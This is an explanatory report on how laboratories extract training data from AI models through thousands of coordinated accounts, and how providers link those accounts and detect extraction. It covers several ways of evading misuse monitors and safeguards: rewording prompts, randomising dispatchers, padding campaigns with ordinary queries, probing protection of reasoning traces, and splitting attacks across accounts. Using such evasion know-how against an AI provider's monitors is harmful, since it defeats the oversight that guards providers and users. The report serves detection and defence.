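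Many exchanges add nothing new to a training set. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, and says most of them were used to clean reasoning Zhipu had already collected. The same trace can therefore be counted twice, once when Zhipu extracts it and again when Zhipu sends it back to Claude for cleaning. A capture-the-flag challenge could likewise be counted at two providers, because it could produce one exchange with the other laboratory's model and another with Claude as the grader. Some requests were mostly unsuccessful tests. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 to learn which ways of asking would get past Anthropic's protection of reasoning traces, and Claude rejected the vast majority.

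In the relay cases, an exchange served a paying customer and may also have become training data. Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude to build infrastructure for developing models and to help with research on model design. Anthropic describes this as going beyond distillation but doesn't say whether the 151 million figure includes it.

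The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a student model gained. DeepSeek's February campaign was small compared with the others, but its 150,000 exchanges are nearly three times the 52,000 pairs used to train Alpaca. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, although it hasn't published the numbers. The gain also depends on what the responses contain. 新智元 reports that OpenAI trained copies of one student model on either full reasoning traces or the summaries and final answers that users see, and that the copy trained on full traces generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. A small campaign that obtains full traces could therefore harm a provider more than a large one that obtains summaries.

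A large volume of traffic does not establish its purpose either. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop that with 28.8 million exchanges "the goal was clearly replication". That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. A reseller with 6,400 customers whose coding agents each sent 100 requests a day would produce the same volume without training anything. Anthropic has better evidence than volume for its allegation about Alibaba, including a fixed instruction it found in the requests that was designed to make Claude write out its reasoning.

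### Totals over different periods

Anthropic's September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods. The count for Xiaomi covers 20 days in spring, the count for DeepSeek covers two weeks in July, and those for Alibaba and Moonshot cover about three months.

The unequal periods also distort the ranking. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day over May, June and July, while DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day during its two weeks. At that pace, DeepSeek would have sent nearly 80 million in three months, though it may not have kept it up. Anthropic does not explain why it counted those 14 days. The daily rate is too high to represent the whole campaign if those were DeepSeek's busiest days, and the total is too low if Anthropic had no data for other weeks.

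A campaign's daily average can vary widely depending on which days are counted. More than 3 million of Zhipu's 3.4 million exchanges fell within ten days, leaving roughly 400,000 for the other seven. Its daily average was therefore about five times higher over the ten busy days than over the other seven.

Anthropic's two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The June letter covers 22 April to 5 June and the September report covers May to July, so both include the five weeks from 1 May. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the letter fell in those five weeks, at least 122 million of those in the September report would remain for the next eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the average in the letter. Alibaba may have increased its activity that much after Anthropic complained to the Senate. Anthropic may also have later linked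 more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, or counted more kinds of request. The September report doesn't include a monthly breakdown, which would help to settle this.

The account figures are just as hard to reconcile. The letter gives a total of about 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic described two main groups, but it gave the number of accounts only for the first, which had nearly 5,000. The second group could have been very large, or the letter's total could have included short-lived accounts that belonged to neither group.

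The same uncertainty affects any claim about growth. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges in February and more than ten times as many in September. Extraction probably grew, since Alibaba's campaign alone was far larger than everything in the February disclosure. But Anthropic had seven more months to improve its detection, and its February disclosure gave no dates, so nobody outside the company can calculate the rate of increase. None of the counts includes conversations that laboratories bought from resellers without the provider noticing.

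### Requests per account

The number of requests per account is more useful to a defender than the total, because it shows how conspicuous each account was. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. A programmer running several coding agents might reach that rate on a busy day, but thousands of accounts averaging it would stand out.

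Moonshot's relay sent far fewer requests per account, with almost 300,000 over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about 6 a day each. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 a day per account. The campaign that OpenAI disclosed had the lowest rate of the three, with 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users over two days, or 2 a day per user.

These rates are approximate and do not all measure the same thing. OpenAI counted only prompts that fitted an extraction pattern, so the 4,000 users in its count may also have sent other prompts. Moonshot reached Claude through a proxy network, whose accounts may also have carried other customers' requests. An average can also hide how an operator uses its accounts. The figures in the June letter average only 26 exchanges a day per account if all 25,000 accounts were active for the whole 45 days. More likely, many were used heavily for a day or two before Anthropic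 banned them, or sat idle in reserve.

The simplest defence is to limit how much each account can send, but at these rates a limit would probably achieve little by itself. With a limit of 500 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed 6,000 accounts on its busiest day instead of 3,500. A limit of 100 would have required 30,000, not many more than the 25,000 that Anthropic attributed to it in June. Either limit would make extraction more expensive, because accounts cost money to buy and maintain. But if each bug takes a legitimate programmer 40 exchanges, a limit of 100 would also stop them partway through their third bug of the day.

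Neither limit would have affected an average account in Moonshot's relay or OpenAI's July case. To constrain the July accounts, OpenAI would have had to limit each user to about one prompt a day, which is too low for ordinary use. Two prompts from one user would not look suspicious. OpenAI noticed the activity because prompts from thousands of users fitted the same pattern, which a provider can see only by comparing accounts.

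## How providers find accounts that act together

A provider usually can't tell at sign-up whether a new customer already has other accounts, so it has to compare accounts after they open. John Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack* showed that this problem has no practical solution unless a trusted authority checks identities.

### The Sybil attack

Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another without a central operator. Giving the same job to several computers helps protect such a network, but this fails if one machine is posing as all of them. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack.

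He argues that two strangers whom a computer knows only through messages can directly prove they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can solve ten puzzles in that time and so pass as ten members. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can collect an unlimited number of identities by reusing the same machine for each puzzle. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help either, because an attacker who already holds enough identities to satisfy the rule can use them to vouch for any number of others.

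An AI provider can check identities more easily than a peer-to-peer network can, because it runs its service centrally and could demand a passport from every customer. A provider that doesn't do this relies on checks by others, such as phone companies and card issuers. Douceur warned against this kind of reliance because a change elsewhere can undermine the checks unnoticed. For AI companies, that change was a market in rented phone numbers and virtual payment cards. Testing newcomers one at a time is also a problem for AI providers, as it is for peer-to-peer networks, because an operator needs the phone number or a recruited person's face for only a few minutes, while the account lasts until the provider bans it.

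Even a perfect identity check would show only that 500 different people opened 500 accounts, not who controls the accounts afterwards. So the provider also has to look for signs in the accounts' activity that the same person or group controls them. This is called account linking.

### From shared features to groups

The provider begins by recording features of each account that one operator's accounts are likely to share. Most of them also have innocent explanations.

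| Feature | Why one operator's accounts may share it | Why unrelated accounts may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | The operator has a limited supply of cards | A family or employer pays for several people |
| Network address | Requests leave through the same proxies | A university or mobile network puts thousands of people behind one address |
| Device and software | One program sends all the requests | Many people use the same popular coding tool |
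| Sign-up time | A merchant opens accounts in batches | A new model or free trial attracts a crowd |
| Activity times | One program distributes the work | People in one time zone keep office hours |
| Prompt template | One training project supplies the questions | An app sends the same instructions for every user |

Next, the provider gives more weight to matches that are rare among unrelated accounts. A shared card number is very strong evidence, whereas a shared Gmail domain is almost worthless. Anthropic's September report describes an account that somebody used to have Claude write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account had a randomly generated email address, created shortly before use, and the operator logged in through proxies that a banned account farm had also used. The proxies were the stronger evidence because few customers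 should share them with a banned farm, while many have odd email addresses. The account turned out to be a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers.

The provider then builds a graph in which each account is a point and a line joins any two accounts whose matches carry enough combined weight. Comparing every pair would take a great deal of computation, since 10 million accounts make about 50 trillion pairs. Software can instead limit the comparison to accounts that already share something fairly uncommon, such as a card or a network address.

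Software then searches the graph for groups. The simplest rule puts two accounts in the same group if any chain of lines connects them. This is fast, but one customer whose account resembles accounts in two unrelated groups could merge them. Stricter methods look for dense groups, in which most members match most of the others. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites several from fraud detection, including Fraudar and Facebook's CopyCatch.

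Finally, people should review the groups before the provider acts on them. A reviewer can find out that 300 similar accounts belong to a programming course, which software might not detect. Reviewing a group is also more practical than reviewing accounts one by one, because the same explanation often applies to hundreds of accounts.

### Why three striking matches can still mislead

The weights in such a system are usually some version of a likelihood ratio, which is how often a match occurs between accounts run by the same operator divided by how often it occurs between unrelated accounts. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

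Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and one campaign controls about 3,200 of them. An analyst then finds two accounts that match on three features.

| Shared feature | Pairs with one operator | Unrelated pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign-up day | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Cards from the same narrow range | 60% | 0.1% | 600 |
| Same software set-up | 80% | 4% | 20 |

If the features are independent, the analyst can multiply the ratios to get 50 × 600 × 20 = 600,000. But both accounts in a random pair belong to the campaign only about once in ten million pairs, so the odds that these two share an operator are 600,000 to 10,000,000, or 0.06 to 1. The probability is a little under 6 percent, so an analyst who banned both accounts on this evidence would usually be wrong.

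The campaign's 3,200 accounts form about 5 million pairs, and about 1.2 million of those match on all three features. Only four in every ten million pairs of unrelated accounts match on all three, but there are 50 trillion such pairs, so about 20 million match by coincidence. Coincidental matches outnumber real links by about 16 to 1.

Matches across a whole group are much stronger evidence of coordination than a single matching pair. Among 10 million accounts, 20 million coincidental pairs amount to about four matches per ordinary account, whereas each account in the campaign matches nearly 770 others. Accounts with hundreds of matches are therefore easy to identify.

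A known group also changes the calculation for the next suspicious account, because the analyst only has to ask whether the account belongs to that group, not whether two arbitrary accounts share an operator. About one account in 3,100 belongs to the group. If a match with the group's typical features has the same combined ratio of 600,000, the odds that the account belongs to it become roughly 190 to 1.

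### How a shared proxy breaks the arithmetic

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, among unrelated accounts, one match doesn't make the others more likely, and in practice it often does. Suppose 200 students begin a course on the same day, use laptops the university set up identically, and pay with cards from the bank on campus. Any two of them match on all three features. Being classmates explains all three matches, so an analyst who multiplies the ratios to get 600,000 has counted one fact three times.

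Looking at the whole group does not fix this error, because the students' accounts form a dense group too. Each one matches 199 others, far more than the four that coincidence would produce.

Shared proxies can make unrelated accounts look coordinated to AI providers. Programmers in Chengdu and Hangzhou who have never met may use the same cheap proxy supplier. Their accounts may then share a network address, foreign virtual cards from the same popular issuer, and software settings that don't fit their supposed location. All these matches arise because the programmers live where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. If a laboratory uses the same supplier, its accounts can end up in the same dense group as the programmers' accounts.

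A transfer station's accounts have one operator, the reseller, so a provider is right to link them, but that link doesn't show that the reseller's customers are working together. Merchants further up the supply chain can also sell accounts from one batch to two competing stations. A provider could wrongly link those accounts to one operator because they share sign-up days, phone suppliers and cards, even though different people control them.

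A careful system would treat features with a common cause as one piece of evidence. If two accounts use the same proxy, the provider needs to know how often unrelated users of that proxy also share a card range. Suppose they do so 60 percent of the time, as often as accounts with one operator. The ratio for the card range is then 1 instead of 600, and the total in the example is 1,000 instead of 600,000. To make this correction, the provider needs good data on ordinary proxy users, who have strong reasons to hide.

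### SynchroTrap, a method from social networks

Social networks had to solve this problem long before AI companies did, because people sell fake followers and "likes" in bulk. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Duke University researchers and Facebook engineers developed and ran on Facebook and Instagram. It looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time.

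SynchroTrap reduces each action to the account, the time, and a "constraint object", which is something an attacker cannot easily vary. For logins and photo uploads, Cao and colleagues used the network address, since attackers have a limited number of machines. For Instagram follows, they used the account being followed, since a customer who buys 5,000 followers wants them all on one account.

Two actions by different accounts match if they have the same constraint object and fall within a set time of each other, for instance one hour. SynchroTrap then measures how similar two accounts are over a longer period, such as a week:

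similarity = matched actions ÷ (actions of the first account + actions of the second − matched actions)

This measure, called Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap. If one account logs in ten times from an address during the week, another logs in twelve times from the same address, and eight of the logins match, their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 12 − 8), or about 0.57. Two housemates who share a connection might have a few matching logins, but they would be unlikely to log in at matching times so often in a week.

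The system links every pair of accounts whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold and treats each connected set as a group. For actions that an account can take only once per object, such as installing an app, it calculates similarity across all objects together. It counts matches daily and adds up the counts weekly, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole comparison. Facebook's security team kept only groups of more than 200 accounts, because experience had shown that almost every account in groups that large was malicious. Within a group, the system cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account. This protected the legitimate actions of people who were still using their hijacked accounts.

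In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples and confirmed 99.0 percent of the accounts flagged for fake page likes, 99.7 percent for Instagram follows, and all of those flagged for app installations, photo uploads and logins. Facebook's other detection methods missed about 1.9 million of the accounts that month.

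These impressive results measure only how often SynchroTrap was right about the accounts it flagged, not how many it missed. Its minimum group size means it must miss some, and the same limit would matter for AI services. According to Anthropic, Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts. Splitting them into two unconnected pools would have put both below Facebook's threshold.

Cao and colleagues also argue that SynchroTrap limits even an attacker with unlimited accounts. Accounts that share a network address must act at different times to avoid matching, and only so many timetables differ enough. Cao and colleagues prove that the number of accounts that can share an address undetected is at most C(*w*, ⌊*w*/2⌋), the number of ways to choose half of the *w* matching windows in the period. With one-hour windows and a one-week period, *w* is 168 and the bound is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too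 high to constrain any real attacker. The true limit may be far lower when the similarity threshold is strict, but they note that finding it is an open mathematical problem. The expense of spreading the work over more time or more addresses is probably a better protection.

### What changes on an AI service

Cao and colleagues thought the approach would also work for webmail and online shops. It is harder to apply to an AI service because the accounts have no obvious common target. Fake followers all have to follow the customer who paid for them, but an operator collecting Claude's answers sends requests to the same few models as everybody else. Network addresses are also less useful when the operator can rent connections through thousands of homes, as Anthropic says Alibaba did.

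Providers can link accounts by a shared prompt template instead of a shared target. Anthropic published an approximate example, a short paragraph asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any business might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts. What the prompts ask for is also evidence of their purpose, but unusual wording shared across accounts is enough to link them.

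However, templates are easy to disguise. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of detecting influence campaigns on Telegram, points out that language models can reword or translate every message in a campaign at no cost, which removes much of the overlap that older detectors relied on. A laboratory that trains language models could do the same to its prompts. It would have to check that the new wording still produced useful answers, but that does not seem a serious obstacle.

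*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) focuses on how a campaign chooses which account sends each request, because rewording the requests doesn't change this pattern. A campaign with many accounts needs a program, called a dispatcher, to make that choice. Some dispatchers go through the accounts in a fixed order. Others use one account until the provider refuses further requests, then switch to the next. Others use a fresh account for each task.

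In the paper's example, eight workers share 40 access keys through one counter. Key 12 is then normally used just after key 11 and just before key 13, whatever the questions are about, and all 40 keys carry nearly equal traffic. Unrelated customers would hardly ever produce such a sequence for long. If a dispatcher instead switches accounts after a refusal, one account would tend to start work moments after another reaches its limit.

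Linking accounts this way could find many that content-based alarms miss. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers* notes that these alarms identify only the accounts whose questions gave them away, usually a minority of the pool. If the provider can recognise the dispatcher, it can use those few accounts to find the rest. An operator could respond by choosing accounts at random. That would remove the fixed order, but the whole pool might still stop sending requests whenever a job ended.

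A shared dispatcher is evidence that the same party controls the accounts, but it is of little help in determining their purpose. For example, users of open-source AI tools openly ask for key rotation to avoid request limits.

In tests reported in *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, monitors that looked at groups of accounts caught spread-out campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks, with false alarms at about 2 percent, while monitors that looked at one account at a time caught essentially none. Whether 2 percent is acceptable depends on how many groups a provider checks. At that rate, a provider that checked 10,000 innocent groups a week would have 200 false alarms to review. The paper also finds that relayed traffic from real users may be impossible to separate from ordinary use. This is a serious limitation because Anthropic accuses both Moonshot and DeepSeek of relaying their own customers'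 questions.

An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack can split it into steps that look harmless and give each step to a different account. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) studies this problem on a service with tens of thousands of users, where the attacker can open any number of accounts. A standard monitor scores how suspicious each request is using only the conversation it belongs to, so it cannot connect steps sent from different accounts. A stateful monitor keeps information from earlier requests and can compare requests across accounts.

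An earlier study, *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), had less encouraging results. Its monitor searched many independent conversations for clusters of harmful requests, but attackers who split up their tasks could still often get past it. Extraction is probably harder to catch this way. The steps of a cyberattack contribute to one harmful result, which a monitor can try to reconstruct, but a laboratory collecting training data may want good answers to thousands of unrelated questions.

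### The signals that providers and agencies disclose

Anthropic's most specific public description of accounts acting together concerns DeepSeek's campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in February. It saw synchronised traffic with identical patterns across accounts that shared payment methods. It concluded that DeepSeek was spreading requests across the accounts to get more answers, keep the work going if some accounts failed, and avoid detection.

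The shared payment methods are probably the strongest part of this evidence, because unrelated customers seldom pay with the same card. Synchronised traffic could come from an ordinary company whose software runs every hour, and identical patterns could come from a popular app. Anthropic did not say how many accounts shared a payment method or how closely their timing matched, so outsiders cannot calculate odds like those in the example above.

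Anthropic says Moonshot's accounts were of different types and reached Claude by several routes, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Accounts in a mixed pool share fewer features, but the operator has to manage several kinds of account.

By September, Anthropic was using account metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks. It said it tries to link these accounts to a particular organisation instead of banning them individually. This makes sense if a station can replace a banned account within hours, because banning accounts one by one gives the operator time to learn what triggered each ban.

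In their September advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that companies monitor usage relative to the subscription, new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A provider can check each of these signals on a single account.

A reseller or a team sharing one flat-rate subscription uses far more of the allowance than a typical subscriber. A replacement account often takes over a banned account's work at once, so it may run at full capacity on its first day, when a new customer would usually still be trying out the service. A personal account that sends as many requests as a company's software probably has more than one person behind it.

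The same signals would also flag some enthusiastic customers. A programmer who subscribes to meet a deadline may reach her limit on the first day and every day that week. Operators can also avoid the signals by using new accounts lightly for a while, but they then pay for accounts that produce little. The average account in Moonshot's relay made about six requests a day and would probably have triggered none of the three.

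The advisory therefore also tells companies to correlate timing and behaviour across pools of accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It lists similar registration and payment details and frequent switching between models as signs of a campaign. It describes StepFun as organising access around pools of employee accounts, with sessions balanced between them.

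Operators already try to remove the details that providers use to link accounts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, reports that they strip identifying information from their traffic, and SecureWorld adds that they do it automatically. This makes accounts harder to match by device and software, but it may also create a new pattern to match. If a program gives every request the same unusually bare description of its software, and few legitimate customers send anything similar, providers could use that description to link the accounts.

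### Missing error rates

No provider appears to have published error rates for the tools it uses to link accounts. Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting systems" and tools for identifying coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but it doesn't say how they work, how often they flag legitimate customers or how many campaign accounts they miss. Published account totals depend on these tools, so a total will be too high if the tools attribute a reseller's unrelated accounts to a laboratory, or too low if they find only the accounts whose operators were careless.

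Providers have a good reason to keep some details secret, since an operator who knew the thresholds could stay just below them. They can still publish results. Facebook kept SynchroTrap's settings confidential but reported how many of the flagged accounts its staff had confirmed. An AI company could have a random sample of linked accounts checked, preferably by outside reviewers, and report how many were confirmed.

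Missed accounts are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of the accounts in a campaign. A provider could partly measure them by buying access from transfer stations, sending recognisable requests through them, and checking whether its tools had already linked the accounts that delivered those requests. This test would cover only resellers willing to sell to a stranger, so the provider would learn little about pools that a laboratory runs itself, such as the employee accounts that the advisory attributes to StepFun.

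## How providers tell extraction from ordinary heavy use

A provider that has linked 500 accounts to one operator still doesn't know what the operator wants. The operator could be a laboratory collecting training data, a reseller serving programmers, or a company that spreads its own work over several accounts. The provider has to look at the prompts sent from the accounts to tell these apart.

### Why one request is not enough

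The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published in February asks for fully reasoned conclusions instead of summaries or charts. A retailer might send it with last quarter's sales figures. A laboratory could send it 50,000 times, each time with a different table, and each request would look much like the retailer's.

Taken together, extraction prompts look different from ordinary use. Anthropic's hallmarks of extraction are massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. The volume is high because a student model needs many examples of each skill, and the prompts repeat because software usually generates them from a template. They cover few areas because the laboratory wants to improve particular skills. A real analyst's requests vary more. She might ask for a chart, then complain about an error in it, then ask for help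 with an email to her manager.

Training value is harder to measure, but the sample prompt gives some idea of it. A student model learns more from an explanation of how the teacher reached its conclusion than from a chart, which would often be enough for a retailer.

Other kinds of misuse are also hard to recognise from one exchange. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The studio's instructions read like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

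### Requests, accounts and groups

The quickest defence is a classifier that scores each request as it arrives, so the provider can block it before the model answers. This works best when the request itself reveals its purpose, as an attempt to obtain hidden reasoning often does. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such attempts. The latest works in two stages and has a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

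The false-positive rate is probably low largely because few ordinary customers try to recover reasoning that Anthropic hides. People who collect ordinary answers would be harder to distinguish from other customers. The rate also doesn't measure how much extraction the classifier misses. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives an early estimate that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent, but that estimate covers several defences together, and Anthropic can only count harvesting that it has recognised.

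Providers can also use the model itself for some of the checking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess a conversation after each response. The assessment covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with 1 percent false positives.

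These figures are for misuse in general, not distillation. They also measure agreement with another classifier, so harm that both missed does not count against the method. Assessing each conversation separately would presumably let through most of the 50,000 data-analyst requests, because each is harmless by itself.

A second approach compares an account's requests with normal use. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) argues for judging a session at a time, because one request contains almost no information and an account's whole history can hide when an attack began. Within a session, a detector can look at how regular the gaps between requests are, whether the user is active at the hours a person would be, and how refusals build up. But a campaign that sends only two requests a day from each account gives such a detector very little data. To catch it, the provider needs a stateful monitor,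 which can compare requests across accounts.

### PRADA, an early detector for single accounts

In 2018, the models at risk were mostly image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". Attackers copied them by using software to alter a few real pictures in controlled steps. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) noticed in *PRADA* that this left an unnatural pattern in the distances between one customer's pictures.

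For each new picture, PRADA measures the distance to the closest earlier picture with the same label. It stores only the more distinctive earlier pictures, to save memory. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards extreme values and uses the Shapiro–Wilk test to check how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² ÷ Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²

Here *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances sorted by size, *x̄* is their average, and *a*ᵢ are fixed weights based on where sorted values from a normal distribution are expected to fall. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution. PRADA raises an alarm if *W* drops below a chosen threshold.

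On a model that reads handwritten digits, a threshold of 0.96 caught two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, and a third, slower attack after 5,560. It raised no false alarms on simulated ordinary customers. On a model that reads road signs, thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90 missed one attack. A threshold of 0.94 caught it but produced many false alarms for a car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer, because the pictures were too similar to fit the curve.

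An attacker could hide the pattern by adding three to ten useless queries for every useful one, but spreading the work over several accounts adds much less overhead. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that enough accounts would defeat PRADA, because it examines each customer separately. PRADA also misses attackers who don't alter pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) found it unsuitable against KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the model with ordinary pictures from another collection.

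PRADA does badly on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested the original method on language model prompts. It flagged 51.6 percent of ordinary users and 49.0 percent of attackers, so it could not tell them apart.

### Comparing batches of prompts

Liu and colleagues' own detector drops the bell curve and compares new traffic with past traffic. Software first turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then takes a batch of 1,500 new prompts, from one account or many, and measures how far the batch as a whole differs from batches of ordinary prompts:

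difference = average similarity within the old batch + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the average similarity within an ordinary batch is 0.30, comparing it with a second ordinary batch would give 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. A batch of medical exam questions might have an internal similarity of 0.50 but a similarity of only 0.25 to ordinary traffic, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing ordinary batches with one another, so it needs no examples of attacks.

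Liu and colleagues tested this on 14 pairings of extraction prompts with ordinary ones. The extraction prompts were medical questions in some pairings and text derived from Wikipedia in others. The detector wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of ordinary batches and caught every batch made up entirely of extraction prompts. It caught 93.7 percent of batches when a tenth of the prompts were for extraction, and 59.0 percent when a twentieth were. Detection requires large batches. In five of the pairings, with a twentieth of the prompts for extraction, cutting the batch from 1,500 prompts to 100 reduced detection from 74.4 percent to 1.2 percent.

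Liu and colleagues also simulated attackers who chose less conspicuous prompts. At the one-twentieth level, detection fell from 84 percent to 70 percent for one such attacker and 78 percent for another, but the accuracy of both attackers' copied models also fell, from 76 percent to about 67 percent. The simulation covered only one task, judging whether film reviews are favourable, and Liu and colleagues warn that stronger attackers could do better.

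Real traffic is less tidy than these pairings. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* ran the same kind of test on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, treating each scrambled network address as an account. The threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but the actual rate was 11.6 percent. The test caught campaigns made up of maths problems in 60 percent of weeks. The false alarms probably occurred because people's interests change from week to week, so a normal week can look unusual next to an earlier one.

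### When ordinary users also move together

According to *The Limits of Query Monitoring*, a detector can pick out a campaign only when no group of ordinary users looks even more unusual in the same week. A homework deadline, for example, can lead hundreds of students to ask about the same problems. The provider therefore has to set its threshold using traffic from whole past weeks, including their deadlines and fads. Shuffling prompts between accounts to simulate normal traffic removes the ordinary coordination that the detector has to tolerate.

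Detectors that work on this principle caught undisguised campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks. In the final test, 50 campaign accounts together sent about 1,640 prompts a week, and the detectors ran on 17 weeks of conversations that had not been used to design them.

One detector also worked when attackers made half of each account's prompts ordinary questions, catching such campaigns in 50 to 96 percent of weeks, depending on the set-up. Two other detectors that had caught undisguised campaigns missed these every time. The successful detector uses only the direction in which an account differs from normal, not how far it differs. If fifty accounts each send half their prompts about maths, they still differ in the same direction, even if none differs by much.

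Detectors caught the most careful imitation of real users at most 4 percent of the time, but disguise reduced what the attacker gained. An undisguised campaign of 3,000 maths prompts raised a small student model's score on a maths test by 10.4 points, while the best campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4. This evidence is thin because it comes from one student model and one test. A student model that already had the skill and needed only to learn the answer format gained as much from disguised campaigns as from undisguised ones.

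Scale is the biggest obstacle to using these detectors. Campaign accounts made up 14 to 50 percent of the accounts examined. When their share was 2.5 percent or less, no detector caught a useful number of them with an acceptable rate of false alarms. A campaign with 5,000 accounts on a service with 10 million makes up only 0.05 percent of accounts, so a provider could not run the detector on everyone. It could first use payment and network details to find part of the campaign, then run the detector to find the rest. Given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, the detector recovered 96 to 100 percent of the whole campaign, although it was told the campaign's size and used a threshold that a real provider could not have known.

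The provider's record of normal traffic also has to be free of extraction traffic. When a campaign grew slowly during the weeks used to set the threshold, the most robust detector's success rate fell from 98 to 32 percent. Contamination can also cause false alarms. When extraction prompts made up 5 percent of the supposedly ordinary reference traffic, Liu and colleagues' detector flagged 62.7 percent of innocent batches. A provider that updates its record of normal traffic every week therefore needs an older copy to check it against.

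### Why most flags can be wrong

If campaign accounts are rare, most of the accounts that even a very accurate detector flags can be legitimate. For example, a service might have 10 million accounts, 5,000 of them in a campaign. A detector that catches 99 percent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others would flag 4,950 campaign accounts and 9,995 legitimate ones.

| | Accounts | Share flagged | Flags |
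|---|---|---|---|
| In the campaign | 5,000 | 99% | 4,950 |
| Everyone else | 9,995,000 | 0.1% | 9,995 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | | 14,945 |

Only about one flag in three is right. If the detector ran every week and made its mistakes at random, it would flag about 5 percent of innocent customers at least once a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same unusual customers repeatedly, so fewer would be affected, but each would be flagged more often. For nine in ten flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent account in 18,000 per run.

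A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. If it confirms 95 percent of the correct flags and only 1 percent of the wrong ones, about 4,700 campaign accounts and 100 innocent ones remain flagged, and 98 percent of the flags are right. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A customer wrongly flagged by one detector may well be wrongly flagged by another that reads the same prompts, so the second check should use a human reviewer or other evidence, such as payment details.

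A false-positive rate also means different things for requests and accounts. Anthropic's figure of under 0.1 percent appears to concern requests. If the true rate were 0.1 percent and errors were spread evenly, a coding agent that needs 40 requests to fix a bug would have a request blocked on about one bug in 25. Anthropic may also charge customers for legitimate requests that it blocks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026).

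Providers also have to decide which flags were wrong, and they seldom know for certain. Lee studied this problem with simulated sessions, about 98 percent of them innocent, because no public dataset labels real sessions as malicious or innocent. Providers have little reason to release one, since it would show how much malicious activity went undetected and help attackers learn what triggers detection.

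The advantage of a simulation is that its designer knows which sessions are malicious. Lee's detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against these true labels, on a measure that combines how many malicious sessions a detector finds with how many of its flags are right. The same detector scored 0.313 against the late and partly mistaken labels that a real safety team would have. Such a team might abandon a good detector because the labels were poor. It could also keep a poor detector if it treats an account as guilty because the detector flagged it and then counts that flag as a success.

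### Legitimate customers who look like distillers

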